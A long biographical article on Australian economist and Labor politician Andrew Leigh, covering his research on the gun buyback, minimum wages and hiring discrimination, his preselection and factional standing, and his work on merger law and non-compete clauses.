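# Andrew Leigh: economist, Labor politician and author

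## Training in law and economics, and academic research

Andrew Leigh (born 1972) is an Australian economist, author and politician who has held a Canberra seat for the Labor Party since 2010. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Hon Dr Andrew Leigh MP*, he has been Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury since May 2025, a junior role outside cabinet and under a senior minister. From 2013 to 2019 he was a shadow minister, an opposition spokesperson on a portfolio. He belongs to none of Labor's factions, the organised groups, mainly the Left and the Right, that bargain over seats and ministries. In April 2010 he won preselection, the party's internal contest to choose its candidate for a seat. Before that he had been a lawyer, a political adviser and, for six years, an academic economist.

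### From law to economics

Leigh earned first-class honours at the University of Sydney in arts in 1994 and in law in 1996. He began working part-time at the Sydney firm Minter Ellison before finishing his law degree. Leigh (2026), in *Academic CV*, dates the rest of his legal career to 1997 and 1998, when he worked full-time at Minter Ellison for a year, served as associate (a judge's clerk) to Justice Michael Kirby of the High Court, and worked briefly at Clifford Chance in London. He then spent two years advising Senator Peter Cook, Labor's deputy leader in the Senate, on trade.

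Leigh went to Harvard in 2000 on a Frank Knox Fellowship. He spent the summer of 2001 at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the centrist wing of the Democrats, where he and Robert Atkinson wrote reports on the digital divide and on moving government services online. Harvard awarded him a master's degree in public administration in 2002 and a doctorate in public policy in 2004. He studied under Robert Putnam, the political scientist who wrote *Bowling Alone*, on the decline of American clubs and associations. Putnam influenced him, and the two published a short article together in 2002, but Putnam was not on his thesis committee. The committee for the thesis, "Essays in Poverty and Inequality", consisted of the sociologist Christopher Jencks and the economists Caroline Hoxby and David Ellwood. Leigh later published with both Jencks and Hoxby.

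The Australian National University (ANU) hired Leigh in July 2004. The Parliament of Australia and Harvard Kennedy School's *Andrew Leigh* both list him as Professor of Economics from 2004 to 2010. His own CV, which is presumably right, lists him as a Fellow until January 2008 and an Associate Professor from February 2008 to March 2009. He would then have been a full professor only from about April 2009 until he resigned in July 2010. While at ANU, he also worked for the Australian Treasury as a principal adviser, in two stints between July 2008 and February 2009, and wrote a fortnightly column for the *Australian Financial Review*.

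### The gun buyback

Much of Leigh's research relied on natural experiments, which use an event or rule change, rather than assignment by the researcher, to compare affected and unaffected groups. His best-known example concerned the National Firearms Agreement, which the federal, state and territory governments adopted after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. The agreement banned most self-loading rifles and shotguns, tightened licensing and paid owners market prices for the weapons they had to surrender. Owners handed in around 650,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the national stock.

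The ban applied everywhere at once, which left no untouched state to serve as a comparison. Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, got around this by comparing doses. Tasmania gave up 7,302 guns per 100,000 residents and the Australian Capital Territory only 1,698. If the buyback saved lives, gun deaths should have fallen furthest where owners surrendered most guns. Their simplest model has one line:

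change in death rate = α + β × (guns bought back per head) + error

They fitted it to eight data points, one for each state and territory, using the change from its 1990–95 average to its 1998–2003 average. A buyback of 3,500 guns per 100,000 people, about the national average, was associated with 1.9 fewer firearm suicides per 100,000 a year (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.9), a fall of 74% from the earlier average of 2.55. A fuller model, using annual figures for every state and territory from 1968 to 2006, gave a fall of between 45% and 78%, depending on the controls.

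The evidence on homicide was much weaker. The simple model implied a 36% fall in firearm homicides, but Australia had so few of them that the confidence interval ranged from a fall larger than the entire rate to a substantial rise. Some versions of the annual model showed statistically significant falls, but these were no longer significant once Leigh and Neill removed the effect of the Port Arthur deaths.

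A fall in gun deaths may also not reduce total deaths, because people who would have used a gun may use another method. In the simple model, firearm suicides fell by an estimated 1.9 per 100,000 and non-firearm suicides rose by 1.7, leaving total suicides almost unchanged, though the estimate for the total is too imprecise to show much either way. Leigh and Neill conceded that they could not statistically rule out complete switching between methods, but they thought it improbable. The rise in non-firearm suicides in high-buyback states came mostly after 2002, and was two to five times as large as the fall in firearm suicides over the same years. Substitution would not be expected to start six years late or to exceed the fall in firearm suicides, so they suspected a change in how officials recorded suicides. This is a reasonable answer to the claim of full switching, but it doesn't rule out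 partial switching.

Other researchers have disputed the result. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi, in *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths*, searched the national death series for a sudden break and concluded that the agreement had no large effect on firearm homicide or suicide. Leigh and Neill replied that a national series has no control group, so any other shock around 1997 could hide or mimic the law's effect. A related objection is that gun deaths were already falling. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts Explain the Decline in Suicide Deaths in Australia* traces the drop in firearm suicides to a decline in attempts that began before the buyback. Leigh and Neill had allowed for separate trends in each state and a break in those trends in 1988, and their estimates for firearm suicide mostly held or grew.

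The most serious objection to Leigh and Neill's design came in 2016 from the public health researcher Simon Chapman and colleagues. According to Duenow and Connelly (2023) in *The effect of gun buy-back law reform on homicides and suicides*, Chapman's group found that the pattern Leigh and Neill attributed to the buyback also appears in non-firearm deaths. Either the reform also affected deaths that didn't involve guns, or the comparison between states reflected something other than guns.

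Duenow and Connelly independently tested the buyback's effect with the synthetic control method, comparing Australia with a weighted mix of other countries whose death rates had tracked Australia's before 1996. The mix was mostly Denmark, Norway and Greece for firearm suicide and over 80% Spain for firearm homicide, though the homicide result held when they dropped Spain. After the buyback, Australia had 0.3 fewer firearm suicides and 0.135 fewer firearm homicides per 100,000 people a year than the comparison mix, or about 77 and 35 fewer deaths a year at today's population. They also found some evidence of switching to other means. Their results match Leigh and Neill's in direction, but their estimate for firearm suicide is under a third of Leigh and Neill's lowest main estimate.

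Studies do not fully agree on which deaths fell. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* summarises an earlier synthetic control study that found a fall in homicides but no significant effect on suicides. This is nearly the reverse of Leigh and Neill's emphasis, although the study could not separate gun deaths from others. Ramchand and Saunders, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, are closer to Leigh and Neill. They count firearm suicides among the outcomes with the strongest evidence of an effect, but note that such deaths were already declining before 1996.

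Leigh has made stronger claims in the press than in the journal. In an Illawarra Mercury column, *Australia's guns policy saving lives*, he wrote that the buyback "continues to save about 200 lives per year". That figure assumes that most of the people spared a gun death did not die by other means, which his data could not establish. The study has nonetheless been used in political debate for years. InDaily's *Did government gun buybacks reduce the number of gun deaths in Australia?* (2017) reported that the former deputy prime minister Tim Fischer cited Neill and Leigh when fact-checkers asked for his sources on gun deaths, and that a shooters' association responded by citing Lee and Suardi.

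### Minimum wages and job applications

Leigh used a more conventional natural experiment to study the minimum wage. Western Australia raised its statutory minimum six times between 1994 and 2001, while the other states did not change their rules. In "Employment Effects of Minimum Wages" (2003), Leigh compared the share of people in work in Western Australia with the share in the rest of the country, before and after each rise. Employment in the state fell relative to elsewhere. After a published correction, he estimated an elasticity of about −0.3, meaning that a 10% rise in the minimum wage was associated with a fall of around 3% in employment. The losses were heaviest among the young.

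Taken at face value, that number is startling. Few Western Australians earned the state minimum, because awards (legally binding pay scales for an industry or occupation) governed most low-paid jobs, and it is hard to see how a small rise for a small group could eliminate so many jobs across the state. The labour researcher Ian Watson challenged the study in the *Australian Economic Review*, and Leigh replied there in 2004. The study carries the least weight of the three described here because all six wage rises took place in one state. Western Australia depends more on mining than the eastern states do, and if its economy was diverging from the national one throughout, the six rises were not independent experiments.

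Leigh returned to the subject in 2007 to ask whether a higher minimum wage helps the poor. He found that Australians on or near the minimum wage were most likely to live in middle-income households, since many of the poorest households have nobody in work. He doubted that raising the minimum wage would do much to narrow the gap in family incomes.

A randomised trial assigns people or cases to a treatment or comparison group by chance, so researchers don't have to find groups that are already comparable. Leigh ran one with Alison Booth, an ANU labour economist, and Elena Varganova, published in 2012 as "Does Racial and Ethnic Discrimination Vary Across Minority Groups?". They sent more than 4,000 fictional applications to employers in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane who were advertising entry-level jobs in areas such as waiting tables, data entry and sales. Every applicant had gone to school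 in Australia, and each CV carried a randomly assigned Anglo-Saxon, Indigenous, Italian, Chinese or Middle Eastern name. Because of this random assignment, a systematic gap in replies has to come from how employers reacted to the name.

An applicant with a Chinese name had to send 68% more applications than one with an Anglo-Saxon name to get the same number of interviews. The figure was 64% for Middle Eastern names, 35% for Indigenous names and 12% for Italian names. Booth, Leigh and Varganova interpreted the small gap for Italian names as a sign that discrimination fades as a migrant group becomes established. The results are consistent with that interpretation but cannot confirm it, because the experiment compared the groups at only one point in time and they differ in much more than when they arrived.

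The most serious published objection predates the study and applies to the whole method. In the 1990s the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out that employers may not regard applicants with matched CVs as equal. Suppose an employer believes that two groups have the same average ability but that ability varies more in one of them. If the CVs are mediocre and the employer wants only exceptional candidates, the group with the wider spread gets more calls. If the CVs are strong, the other group gets more. A gap in callbacks may therefore reflect guesses about risk as well as dislike or stereotypes. The finding of unequal treatment stands, because applicants with Chinese names lose interviews in either case, but the explanation for it is less secure. The experiment also measured only invitations to interview, so it cannot show who would have got the job.

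### Two books and a claim about inequality

Leigh turned his research on community life into *Disconnected*, a book on social capital published in 2010, the year he entered parliament. Leigh (2026), in *Address to the National Press Club, Canberra*, defines social capital as "the invisible infrastructure of a country", meaning whether people trust one another, join things and volunteer. In the book, he applies Putnam's question to Australia and finds a similar decline in churches, unions, political parties and clubs. He built on several years of smaller studies, including his 2006 article on trust in Australian neighbourhoods. That article reported lower trust in places where people spoke many different languages and among people with long commutes, but no link between trust and local inequality. The last finding is in tension with his often-stated later view that rising inequality strains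 the social fabric, though comparing neighbourhoods at one moment cannot establish how inequality affects a nation over decades.

*Battlers and Billionaires* (2013, updated in 2024) grew out of a longer project with the British economist Anthony Atkinson, a pioneer in measuring inequality. Household surveys go back only a few decades and tend to miss the very rich, so Atkinson and Leigh used tax records, which go back much further. They divided the incomes that top earners had reported to the tax office by an estimate of all personal income in Australia to calculate the share going to the top 1% or 10% for most years from 1921 to 2003. The share of the richest fell from the 1920s to the mid-1940s, rose briefly after the war, declined until the early 1980s and then climbed quickly. In the book, Leigh describes an egalitarian country becoming less equal, and attributes the change to technology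 and globalisation, weaker unions and lower taxes on top earners.

As a politician, Leigh has simplified these findings to the claim that Australian inequality is at a 75-year high, which his own data do not fully support. In 2007, he and Atkinson wrote that the top income share was higher than at any time in the previous fifty years. They chose fifty years carefully, because a boom in wool prices around 1950 had made many graziers suddenly rich and pushed the share up sharply. A 75-year period ending in the 2010s starts around 1940, so it includes that spike.

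The claim also depends on using the top share as a measure of overall inequality. Leigh had defended this use in another 2007 paper, which showed that top shares in rich countries tend to move with broader measures. Recent Australian figures fit that pattern less well. On the Australian Bureau of Statistics' measure of household income after tax, the Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one household has everything) peaked at 0.336 in 2007–08 and stood at 0.324 in 2019–20. Inequality on that measure is clearly higher than in the mid-1990s and has been roughly flat since the financial crisis. The evidence supports the claim that inequality is "much higher than in 1980" well, but it does not establish the 75-year version.

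Leigh's move to parliament cut some of this work short. He held a $295,000 grant from the Australian Research Council to study the causes and consequences of inequality, which the council refused to transfer to other researchers when he resigned from ANU. In 2011, the year after he resigned, the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia elected him a fellow. That year, when he was a backbench member of parliament, the Economic Society of Australia also gave him its Young Economist Award, which recognises a contribution to economic knowledge. Region's *Andrew Leigh MP* describes it as a prize given every two years to the best Australian economist under 40.

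## Election to parliament, party factions and the posts he has held

Leigh first stood for parliament at 22, as Labor's candidate for Northcott, a safe Liberal seat in Sydney, in the 1995 New South Wales state election. He gained a swing of eight points but lost by a wide margin to Barry O'Farrell, who later became premier. Leigh had joined the party at 18 and spent about five years of the 1990s in its Left faction. He also published a paper on Labor's factions, "Factions and Fractions". By the time he sought a federal seat, he belonged to neither the Left nor the Right.

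### The contest for Fraser

Early in 2010 Bob McMullan announced that he would retire from Fraser, which covered the northern half of Canberra. Labor had held the seat since its creation in 1974, so the contest that mattered was the one to choose Labor's candidate. Labor customarily shared its Canberra seats between the factions and unaligned members. The Left held the Senate place, the Right held the neighbouring seat of Canberra, and McMullan, who was unaligned, held Fraser. Crikey explained before the vote that Fraser had a strong unaligned grouping, which could not always beat the Left and the Right combined but had kept McMullan in his seat.

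The faction leaders planned to end that arrangement. Mary Wood of the Right would take Canberra, where the sitting member was also leaving, and Nick Martin of the Left, Labor's assistant national secretary, would take Fraser. To hold members to the bargain, the leaders ordered a "show-and-tell" ballot. According to johnboy (2010) in *ALP Membership revolting?*, a post on a Canberra news site, members were to vote in pairs and show each other their ballot papers. Prominent members urged the rank and file to ignore the order.

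Eight candidates stood. Besides Martin, Leigh's main rivals were the constitutional lawyer George Williams, the dentist Chris Bourke and Michael Pilbrow, a former diplomat who had led a group that set up a community health co-operative. According to *Preselection 2010*, an insider's account, 241 party members voted after five weeks of campaigning.

Voters ranked the candidates, and when a candidate was eliminated, those votes passed to each voter's next choice. A candidate with a large, loyal bloc could therefore lead the early counts and still lose, as Martin did on 24 April. According to Crikey, he received almost no preferences from unaligned voters, and Leigh beat him 144 to 96. Leigh and his wife had campaigned by phone for weeks. He had also agreed to swap preferences with Williams, which put him ahead of Pilbrow. Williams was running for Labor Unity, a small sub-faction of the Right,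 so Leigh's victory over the factions was partly due to a deal with a factional candidate.

Dennis Glover, a Labor speechwriter and friend, later said Leigh was possibly the only member of caucus (Labor's federal MPs and senators) to have been chosen in an open ballot free of factional manipulation. But David Walker (2025), in *Andrew Leigh: Influence from the outer*, describes Leigh as the candidate of ACT Labor's "independent" faction and argues that joining it won him the seat. That seems right, because the Left already had its candidate and the larger part of the Right had withdrawn its own under the deal, so an ambitious outsider had little to gain from joining either.

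The general election in August was easier. The Australian Electoral Commission's *ACT DIVISION* (2010) gives Leigh 45.8% of first preferences and 64.2% after preferences were distributed, with most of the difference coming from Greens voters.

He has held the seat ever since. The electoral commission planned to name a Victorian seat after Malcolm Fraser, the former prime minister, so in 2016 it changed the name of Leigh's Canberra seat from Fraser to Fenner, after the virologist Frank Fenner. The old name had honoured Jim Fraser, a popular local member of the 1950s and 1960s, and Jon Stanhope, a former chief minister of the territory, complained that the change slighted Jim Fraser. Later boundary changes removed the inner northern suburbs. Fenner is still a safe Labor seat, and Leigh won 72% of the vote after preferences in 2025.

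### A liberal in the Labor Party

Leigh set out his politics in his first speech to the House in October 2010. He wanted economic growth with widely shared benefits, and public services that did not vary with income, ethnicity or postcode. His model was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the American senator and social scientist, who began by expecting any social policy to have no measurable effect. In *Andrew Leigh (ALP-Fraser)*, Leigh (2010) therefore preferred "modest reformers" who test their ideas over ideologues who are already sure of the answer.

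He also described Labor as the meeting point of "two powerful rivers", egalitarianism and liberalism. By liberalism he meant protection for minorities and free speech for unpopular opinions. He claimed for Labor the legacy of Alfred Deakin, the early prime minister who led Australia's liberals before they merged with the conservatives in 1909. Leigh (2012) developed this into a programme in *On Labor And Liberalism*, arguing that Labor should defend open markets as the best way of generating wealth, permanently reject trade barriers, welcome immigration and use market mechanisms to protect the environment. He argued that the Liberal Party had become conservative and had left social liberalism to Labor.

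Deakin is an awkward predecessor for that programme because he supported racially discriminatory immigration and high tariffs. Leigh admitted this and thought the illiberal views easy to "amputate", but removing them leaves little of Deakin's position on immigration and trade, the two questions on which Leigh most wanted a liberal example. Leigh had better evidence in Labor's own record, above all the floating of the dollar and the cuts to trade barriers under Bob Hawke.

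The objections from inside the party were mainly about Labor's identity and had little to do with Deakin's views on race. Glover, replying to the speech, wanted Labor to remain a social democratic party and not define itself by free-market reform. The Chifley Research Centre, Labor's think tank, welcomed Leigh's contribution in a published response and advised the party to look for renewal in its own tradition. Leigh made the same case in 2019 in nearly the same words, this time naming Scott Morrison rather than Tony Abbott as John Howard's intellectual heir. By then, The Canberra Times reported, he was also presenting it as a way to win votes from small businesses and disaffected Liberals.

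### Posts since 2013

Leigh has never been a full minister. These are his posts in government and opposition, with the dates that the Parliament of Australia gives:

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 25 March – 1 July 2013 | Parliamentary Secretary to the Prime Minister |
| 18 October 2013 – 2 June 2019 | Shadow Assistant Treasurer |
| 18 October 2013 – 23 July 2016 | Shadow Minister for Competition |
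| 23 July 2016 – 2 June 2019 | Shadow Minister for Competition and Productivity; for Charities and Not-for-Profits; for Trade in Services |
| 2 June 2019 – 23 May 2022 | Shadow Assistant Minister for Treasury; for Charities |
| 1 June 2022 – 13 May 2025 | Assistant Minister for Competition, Charities and Treasury |
| 31 May 2023 – 13 May 2025 | Assistant Minister for Employment |
| Since 13 May 2025 | Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury |

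Julia Gillard made Leigh a parliamentary secretary, a post now called assistant minister, after a failed challenge to her leadership in which he had supported her. He lost the job three months later when Kevin Rudd replaced her. After Labor's defeat that September, the new leader, Bill Shorten, made him shadow assistant treasurer. The Canberra Times described this as a frontbench position for a non-aligned member.

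### The demotion of 2019

Caucus chooses Labor's front bench, and the leader then assigns the portfolios. In practice, the Left and Right factions each get places roughly in proportion to their numbers and decide who fills them. A caucus member who belongs to neither faction therefore relies on someone else being willing to give them a place.

In 2013, by Leigh's own count, caucus had 35 members from the Left, 48 from the Right and three from neither. If there were 30 frontbench places, as there were in 2019, a strictly proportional split would have given the three unaligned members just over one place, and Leigh held one. By 2016 he was the only unaligned member left, which would have entitled him to about a third of a place. He stayed on the front bench that year, but Shorten enlarged it to save an ally, Kim Carr, and The Conversation's *Shorten provides Kim Carr with life raft* reported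 that the arrangement cost Leigh $40,000 in pay. From 2019 there were two unaligned members in a caucus of about 94, which would have entitled them to roughly two-thirds of a place between them. The factions bargain over places rather than follow an exact formula, but Leigh's fortunes have closely matched these proportions.

In May 2019, after Labor lost another election, Anthony Albanese became leader and the two factions divided all 30 frontbench places between them. Leigh, who belonged to neither faction, lost his place. The Canberra Times called him a factional casualty. He congratulated those chosen and urged other non-aligned members to stay active in the party.

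Norman Abjorensen, a political scientist at ANU, told Jacobs (2019), in *Leigh pays factional price as he's dropped from shadow ministry*, that dropping Leigh exposed the limits of Albanese's leadership, because Albanese had managed to get Kristina Keneally onto the front bench but not Leigh. The comparison is a little unfair. Keneally took one of the Right's places, which Ed Husic gave up for her, whereas a faction would have had to lose a place to make room for Leigh.

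The Conversation noted that Albanese, as leader, could fill some lower posts himself. He first offered Leigh the deputy chair of the House economics committee, and within days made him shadow assistant minister for treasury. The new job ranked below his old one, but parliament's dates show no gap between the two.

### The speech against the "duopoly"

Leigh publicly attacked Labor's faction system in July 2023, while serving in a government that depended on it. He began with the best case for factions, saying they may have given Labor the stability that helped it win office federally and in almost every state. They had also helped the party meet its targets for women, who by then made up 53% of caucus. Preselections decided one at a time can pass over the same groups repeatedly, whereas a faction can consider all the seats together.

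Leigh complained that Labor now had only two factions and almost nobody outside them. In 1984 a third group, the Centre Left, had a quarter of caucus, and ten members belonged to no faction. The Centre Left had effectively disappeared after the 2007 election. Leigh, by then the assistant minister for competition, compared the result to a market with two sellers, who find it easier to make deals than to compete. He said that policy disputes ministers once argued in front of party conferences were now settled privately, and that new members had to pick a side before they knew what they thought. This is hard on someone "socially progressive but economically rational", a description that fits Leigh himself.

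He was most specific about internal elections. In some places a faction sets up its own table in the voting room, where an official fills in each member's ballot paper. In Victoria a "Stability Pact" dating from 2006 assigns every winnable seat to the Left or the Right, and each agrees not to contest the other's. Local members and a central committee have equal weight in Victorian preselections, so a candidate with 90% of the local vote and 5% of the committee's averages 47.5% and loses. Leigh cited an unnamed activist's tally that only 10 of 143 Victorian preselections over about two decades had gone to a vote of ordinary members. The tally rests on that one person's word, but the pact is damaging enough without it. "Duopoly" may be too mild a word for the arrangement, which is closer to a cartel because the factions have agreed not to compete for each other's seats.

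Leigh has also argued that Labor MPs should have more freedom to dissent from caucus decisions. Labor expects its MPs to vote in parliament as caucus has decided, and factions expect their members to vote together inside caucus. In 2021 the Right had 49 of 94 caucus members, so if it voted as a bloc, a majority of 25 within the faction could in principle decide how all 94 voted. In the speech he defended open disagreement partly on the electoral grounds that voters who dislike a Labor policy can still see their opinion represented in the party. Letting MPs vote against caucus decisions goes further than allowing open disagreement, and is harder to reconcile with a party built on collective action.

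In 2023 Leigh asked only that staying out of a faction should be as valid a choice as joining one. This was milder than the earlier proposals of Rudd, who wanted to ban factions, and the former senator John Faulkner, who wanted to stop them from binding their members. It is hard to see what Leigh's request would change, because if the factions kept sharing places by size, two unaligned members would still be too few to get one.

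Colleagues mostly ignored him. The Conversation said that the system suits those who benefit from it, and that Leigh's position had already left him with few allies when promotions were decided.

### Why he has not risen further

Most commentators regard Leigh's rank as a waste of talent. Abjorensen called his removal in 2019 "an appalling loss". Stanhope, who had belonged to no faction in his 43 years in the party, said it showed how little Labor cared about choosing people on merit. Crikey had warned as early as 2010 that Leigh might join McMullan in "backbench limbo".

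The economist Nicholas Gruen, who has often advised Labor, told Walker that a better academic CV does not make someone a better treasurer. To rise in a party room, he said, "You project power, not credentials." Walker adds that Leigh came to full-time politics late. Jim Chalmers, the treasurer, wrote his doctorate on Paul Keating's prime ministership and then worked for a series of politicians, while Leigh spent most of those formative years in law and economics. Expertise does not guarantee success either. John Kerin, the first trained economist to become a Labor treasurer, had a short and unhappy time in the job.

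McMullan's experience supports the factional explanation, since he held the same seat, was also unaligned, and also missed out on a ministry under Rudd. The career of Daniel Mulino, another economist with a doctorate, supports it too. Mulino belongs to the Right, entered parliament nine years after Leigh and is now assistant treasurer, the post Leigh shadowed for more than five years. There is also evidence for Gruen's view. In May 2025 the Right dropped two of its own cabinet ministers, Husic and Mark Dreyfus, after the Left's gains at the election shifted the balance between the factions. Grattan, in *Two ministers and the Nationals discover the limits of loyalty in politics*, took this as proof that factionalism can trump merit, but it also shows that faction membership alone does not protect a minister.

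The factional rule is probably enough to explain why Leigh has no ministry, and Gruen's point helps explain why no leader has made an exception for him. It is impossible to know whether he would have become a minister had he joined the Left or the Right, and on Walker's account he might never have reached parliament that way. Leigh has his own answer to Gruen. He told the Law Society Journal that "politics isn't all about power" and that he wanted to show that ideas can make a difference.

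In his book *The Luck of Politics* (2015), Leigh argued that a political career is more like poker than chess because it depends on luck as well as skill. One of his examples is Charles Griffiths, who spent all 23 of his years as a Labor MP in opposition. Leigh's own luck has been mixed. The factional deal in Fraser collapsed at the right moment for him. But the Centre Left, the faction of his old employer Peter Cook and probably the one that would have suited Leigh best, no longer existed by the time he entered parliament. Labor also lost office when he was 41 and did not regain it until he was 49.

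## Competition, evaluation and productivity policy as assistant minister

Leigh's junior rank makes it hard to say which policies are his. The big decisions on competition and productivity have gone through Jim Chalmers, the treasurer, and the Treasury has done most of the detailed work. Leigh has often argued for a reform early, announced some of its details and defended it in public. The Australian Centre for Evaluation, by far the smallest of these policies, comes closest to being his own project.

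### The merger law

In an ABC Radio Brisbane interview on 18 November (Leigh 2026, *Transcript*), Leigh argued that competition in Australia has weakened over the last couple of decades. He pointed to higher mark-ups (the gap between a firm's prices and its costs) and greater market concentration. Mergers can increase both. Under the old system, companies could choose whether to tell the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) about a merger, and the regulator had to go to court to stop one.

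Parliament passed a new merger law in 2024. According to the ACCC, the compulsory system took effect on 1 January 2026. A company whose deal meets a threshold must now notify the regulator and wait for approval, or obtain a waiver, before completing it. The ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions* gives these main tests:

| Type of deal | The company must notify if |
|---|---|
| Large merged firm | The parties' combined Australian revenue is at least $200 million, and either the target's is at least $50 million or the deal is worth at least $250 million globally |
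| Very large buyer | The buyer's Australian revenue is at least $500 million and the target's is at least $10 million |
| Serial purchases | The buyer meets either size test above, and its purchases of similar businesses over three years add up to $50 million in revenue ($10 million for a very large buyer) |
| Part of a business's assets, since April 2026 | The buyer's revenue is at least $200 million and the deal is worth at least $200 million, or $500 million and $50 million respectively |

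The serial test applies to chains that grow through purchases too small to matter individually. If a group with $500 million in revenue bought three vet practices in three years, each turning over $4 million, it would have to give notice of the third purchase. Coles and Woolworths, the two largest supermarket chains, must give notice of every purchase of a supermarket business, whatever its size, and of many purchases of larger sites. Most share purchases that do not give the buyer control are exempt.

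The ACCC received 158 merger notifications in the year to June 2026, including 13 that companies made voluntarily in 2025, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC publishes FY25/26 data on the new merger control regime*. It approved 115 deals in the first phase of review and sent six to a longer second phase. Companies also applied for 286 waivers. The ACCC decided 92% of all notifications and waiver applications within 20 business days.

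Squire Patton Boggs' *Inside Australia's mandatory merger regime* (2026) reports that waiver applications in the first quarter were more than four times the ACCC's forecast, while full notifications were well below forecast. Many of the waiver applications came from local businesses, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists pubs, restaurants, vets and car dealers among them. According to another firm, Mallesons, the Treasury estimated in 2024 that its draft thresholds would require 300 to 500 deals a year to get clearance. Companies made 431 filings, including waiver applications, in the first six months of 2026, though the thresholds had changed since the draft and some applications were probably precautionary.

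Businesses complain mainly about cost and paperwork. A&O Shearman's *Australian merger control* (2026) lists fees of $8,300 for a waiver and $56,800 for a first-phase review. At those rates, the half-year's filings would cost about $10.6 million, excluding legal fees. MinterEllison, where Leigh once worked, describes considerable complexity and teething problems in *Six months in* (2026), and notes that parliament was considering amendments by mid-year.

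The usual reply is that the system is fast, and A&O Shearman agree that the early signs are broadly positive for dealmakers. But speed doesn't fully answer the complaint, because about 95% of first-phase decisions were approvals, so many companies with harmless deals bear the cost of finding a few harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how many bad mergers companies no longer propose, which can't be measured from the filing figures.

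Lowe reported in *ACCC chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb says new merger regime...* that Chalmers outlined the merger reforms. The ACCC had pushed for lower thresholds than the Treasury proposed. Walker nonetheless credits Leigh with driving the reforms. Leigh's role is clearest in the notification rules. The Australian Treasury's *Mergers and acquisitions* lists changes to these rules that he announced in October 2025, shortly before the system became compulsory.

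### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause limits a worker's freedom to join or start a rival business after leaving a job. Employers traditionally used these clauses to protect trade secrets and client lists, but the clauses now also appear in the contracts of childcare workers, hairdressers and yoga instructors. The Parliament of Australia's library cites a 2023 official survey of 7,000 businesses, 20.8% of which used them. In a poll by the e61 Institute, an economic research group, 22% of respondents had one.

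On 7 September 2026 the government released a draft law to ban the clauses for employees earning less than $190,100 a year. Leigh and Amanda Rishworth, the minister for employment and workplace relations, announced it in *Opening the door to better and higher paying jobs* (Rishworth and Leigh, 2026). Leigh said that nine in ten workers earn less than the threshold.

Mallesons' *The upcoming ban on non-compete, non-poaching restrictions and wage-fixing arrangements* (2026) explains how the draft would work. The draft would cover all casual and piece-rate employees whatever they earn, but not independent contractors. Employers could still use confidentiality agreements, retention bonuses and "garden leave", in which a departing employee stays at home on full pay during the notice period. Including a banned clause in a contract would break the law even if the employer never enforced it. The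 maximum penalty for a company would be $109,200, or about $1.1 million for a serious breach. The draft would also ban clauses that stop departing employees at any income level from recruiting former colleagues. It would treat agreements between firms to fix wages or avoid hiring each other's staff as cartel conduct.

Parliament does not appear to have passed any of this. Consultation closed on 2 October, and a month later LawFuel's *Proposed reforms could change the operation of post-employment restraints* (2026) still described the changes as proposals. In the Brisbane interview Leigh spoke of "getting rid of non-compete clauses from next year", which is too strong even if the law passes in time, because a clause in an existing contract would remain in force until the employer and employee varied the contract. Mallesons found it unclear whether an ordinary pay rise would count as a variation.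 If it would, many old clauses would lapse fairly quickly, but otherwise the workers the reform is meant to free could keep their non-competes for as long as they stay in the job.

The best-known Australian evidence on pay comes from e61, whose researchers linked the official survey of employers to data on their workers. *Non-compete clauses, job mobility and wages in Australia* reports that workers at firms that use non-competes extensively earn 4% less than similar workers at similar firms that use only non-disclosure agreements. The two groups start on similar wages, and the gap opens over their first few years. The e61 Institute (2024) also found that workers at firms that increased their use of non-competes between 2018 and 2023 were afterwards 10% less likely to change jobs. These are correlations, and firms that use non-competes extensively may differ in other ways that lower pay.

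Economists at the Treasury examined whether employers pay workers extra for agreeing to non-compete clauses. In *Non-competes*, Majeed, Davies and colleagues (2025) found no such premium on average, although the clauses were associated with higher wages at very productive firms. They had only one year of data and describe their results as associations. Among the causal studies they list, one field experiment found that a non-compete lowered workers' total earnings by 12% to 16%, and that including one in a job offer cut mobility by 30% to 57%. Another study, using a long-running American survey, found wages 9% higher. The evidence that non-competes keep people in their jobs is therefore firmer than the evidence that they lower pay.

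Leigh has gone further than the research on non-compete clauses, as he did with the gun buyback. The joint release said a ban "could" lift affected workers' wages by up to 4%, or about $2,500 a year. Leigh told reporters the same day that the average worker with a non-compete "loses $2,500 a year" (Leigh, 2026, *Transcript*). A comparison between firms cannot establish what those workers would have earned without the clause.

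Employers object that the ban is unnecessary. Innes Willox, head of the Australian Industry Group, said in Dynamic Business' *Employers say the non-compete ban misses who it actually affects* that courts already refuse to enforce unreasonable clauses, and that many people below the threshold handle commercially sensitive information. The first point is weak because few childcare workers will pay a lawyer to check whether a clause is valid. Majeed and colleagues cite American and Italian studies that link non-competes to lower mobility or pay even where the clauses are unenforceable.

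The second point is stronger. Non-disclosure agreements protect secrets without stopping anyone from changing jobs, but a breach is harder to detect than a move to a competitor. Bonuses also don't count towards the threshold, so the ban would cover a salesperson on a modest salary and very large commissions. Skye Cappuccio of the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia raised a different concern for small businesses, telling Kelly (2026), in *New non-compete Bill could harm SMBs, council says*, that a firm with ten employees can suffer badly if a senior person leaves and takes several colleagues.

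Chalmers announced the ban in the March 2025 budget, as Leigh acknowledged. Leigh claims to have raised the issue early. He was quoting an American figure of 18% before Australia had its own, and some people told him it was "just an American thing".

### *Randomistas* and the Australian Centre for Evaluation

While in opposition, Leigh wrote *Randomistas* (2018), a popular history of randomised trials and an argument for using more of them. One of its examples is Scared Straight, an American programme that took teenagers into prisons to deter them from crime. It sounded sensible and people liked it, but trials found that it made offending more likely. As a minister, Leigh (2023) added a British example, a two-year trial across 300 schools that found no significant benefit from placing social workers in schools, although teachers, pupils and social workers all liked the idea.

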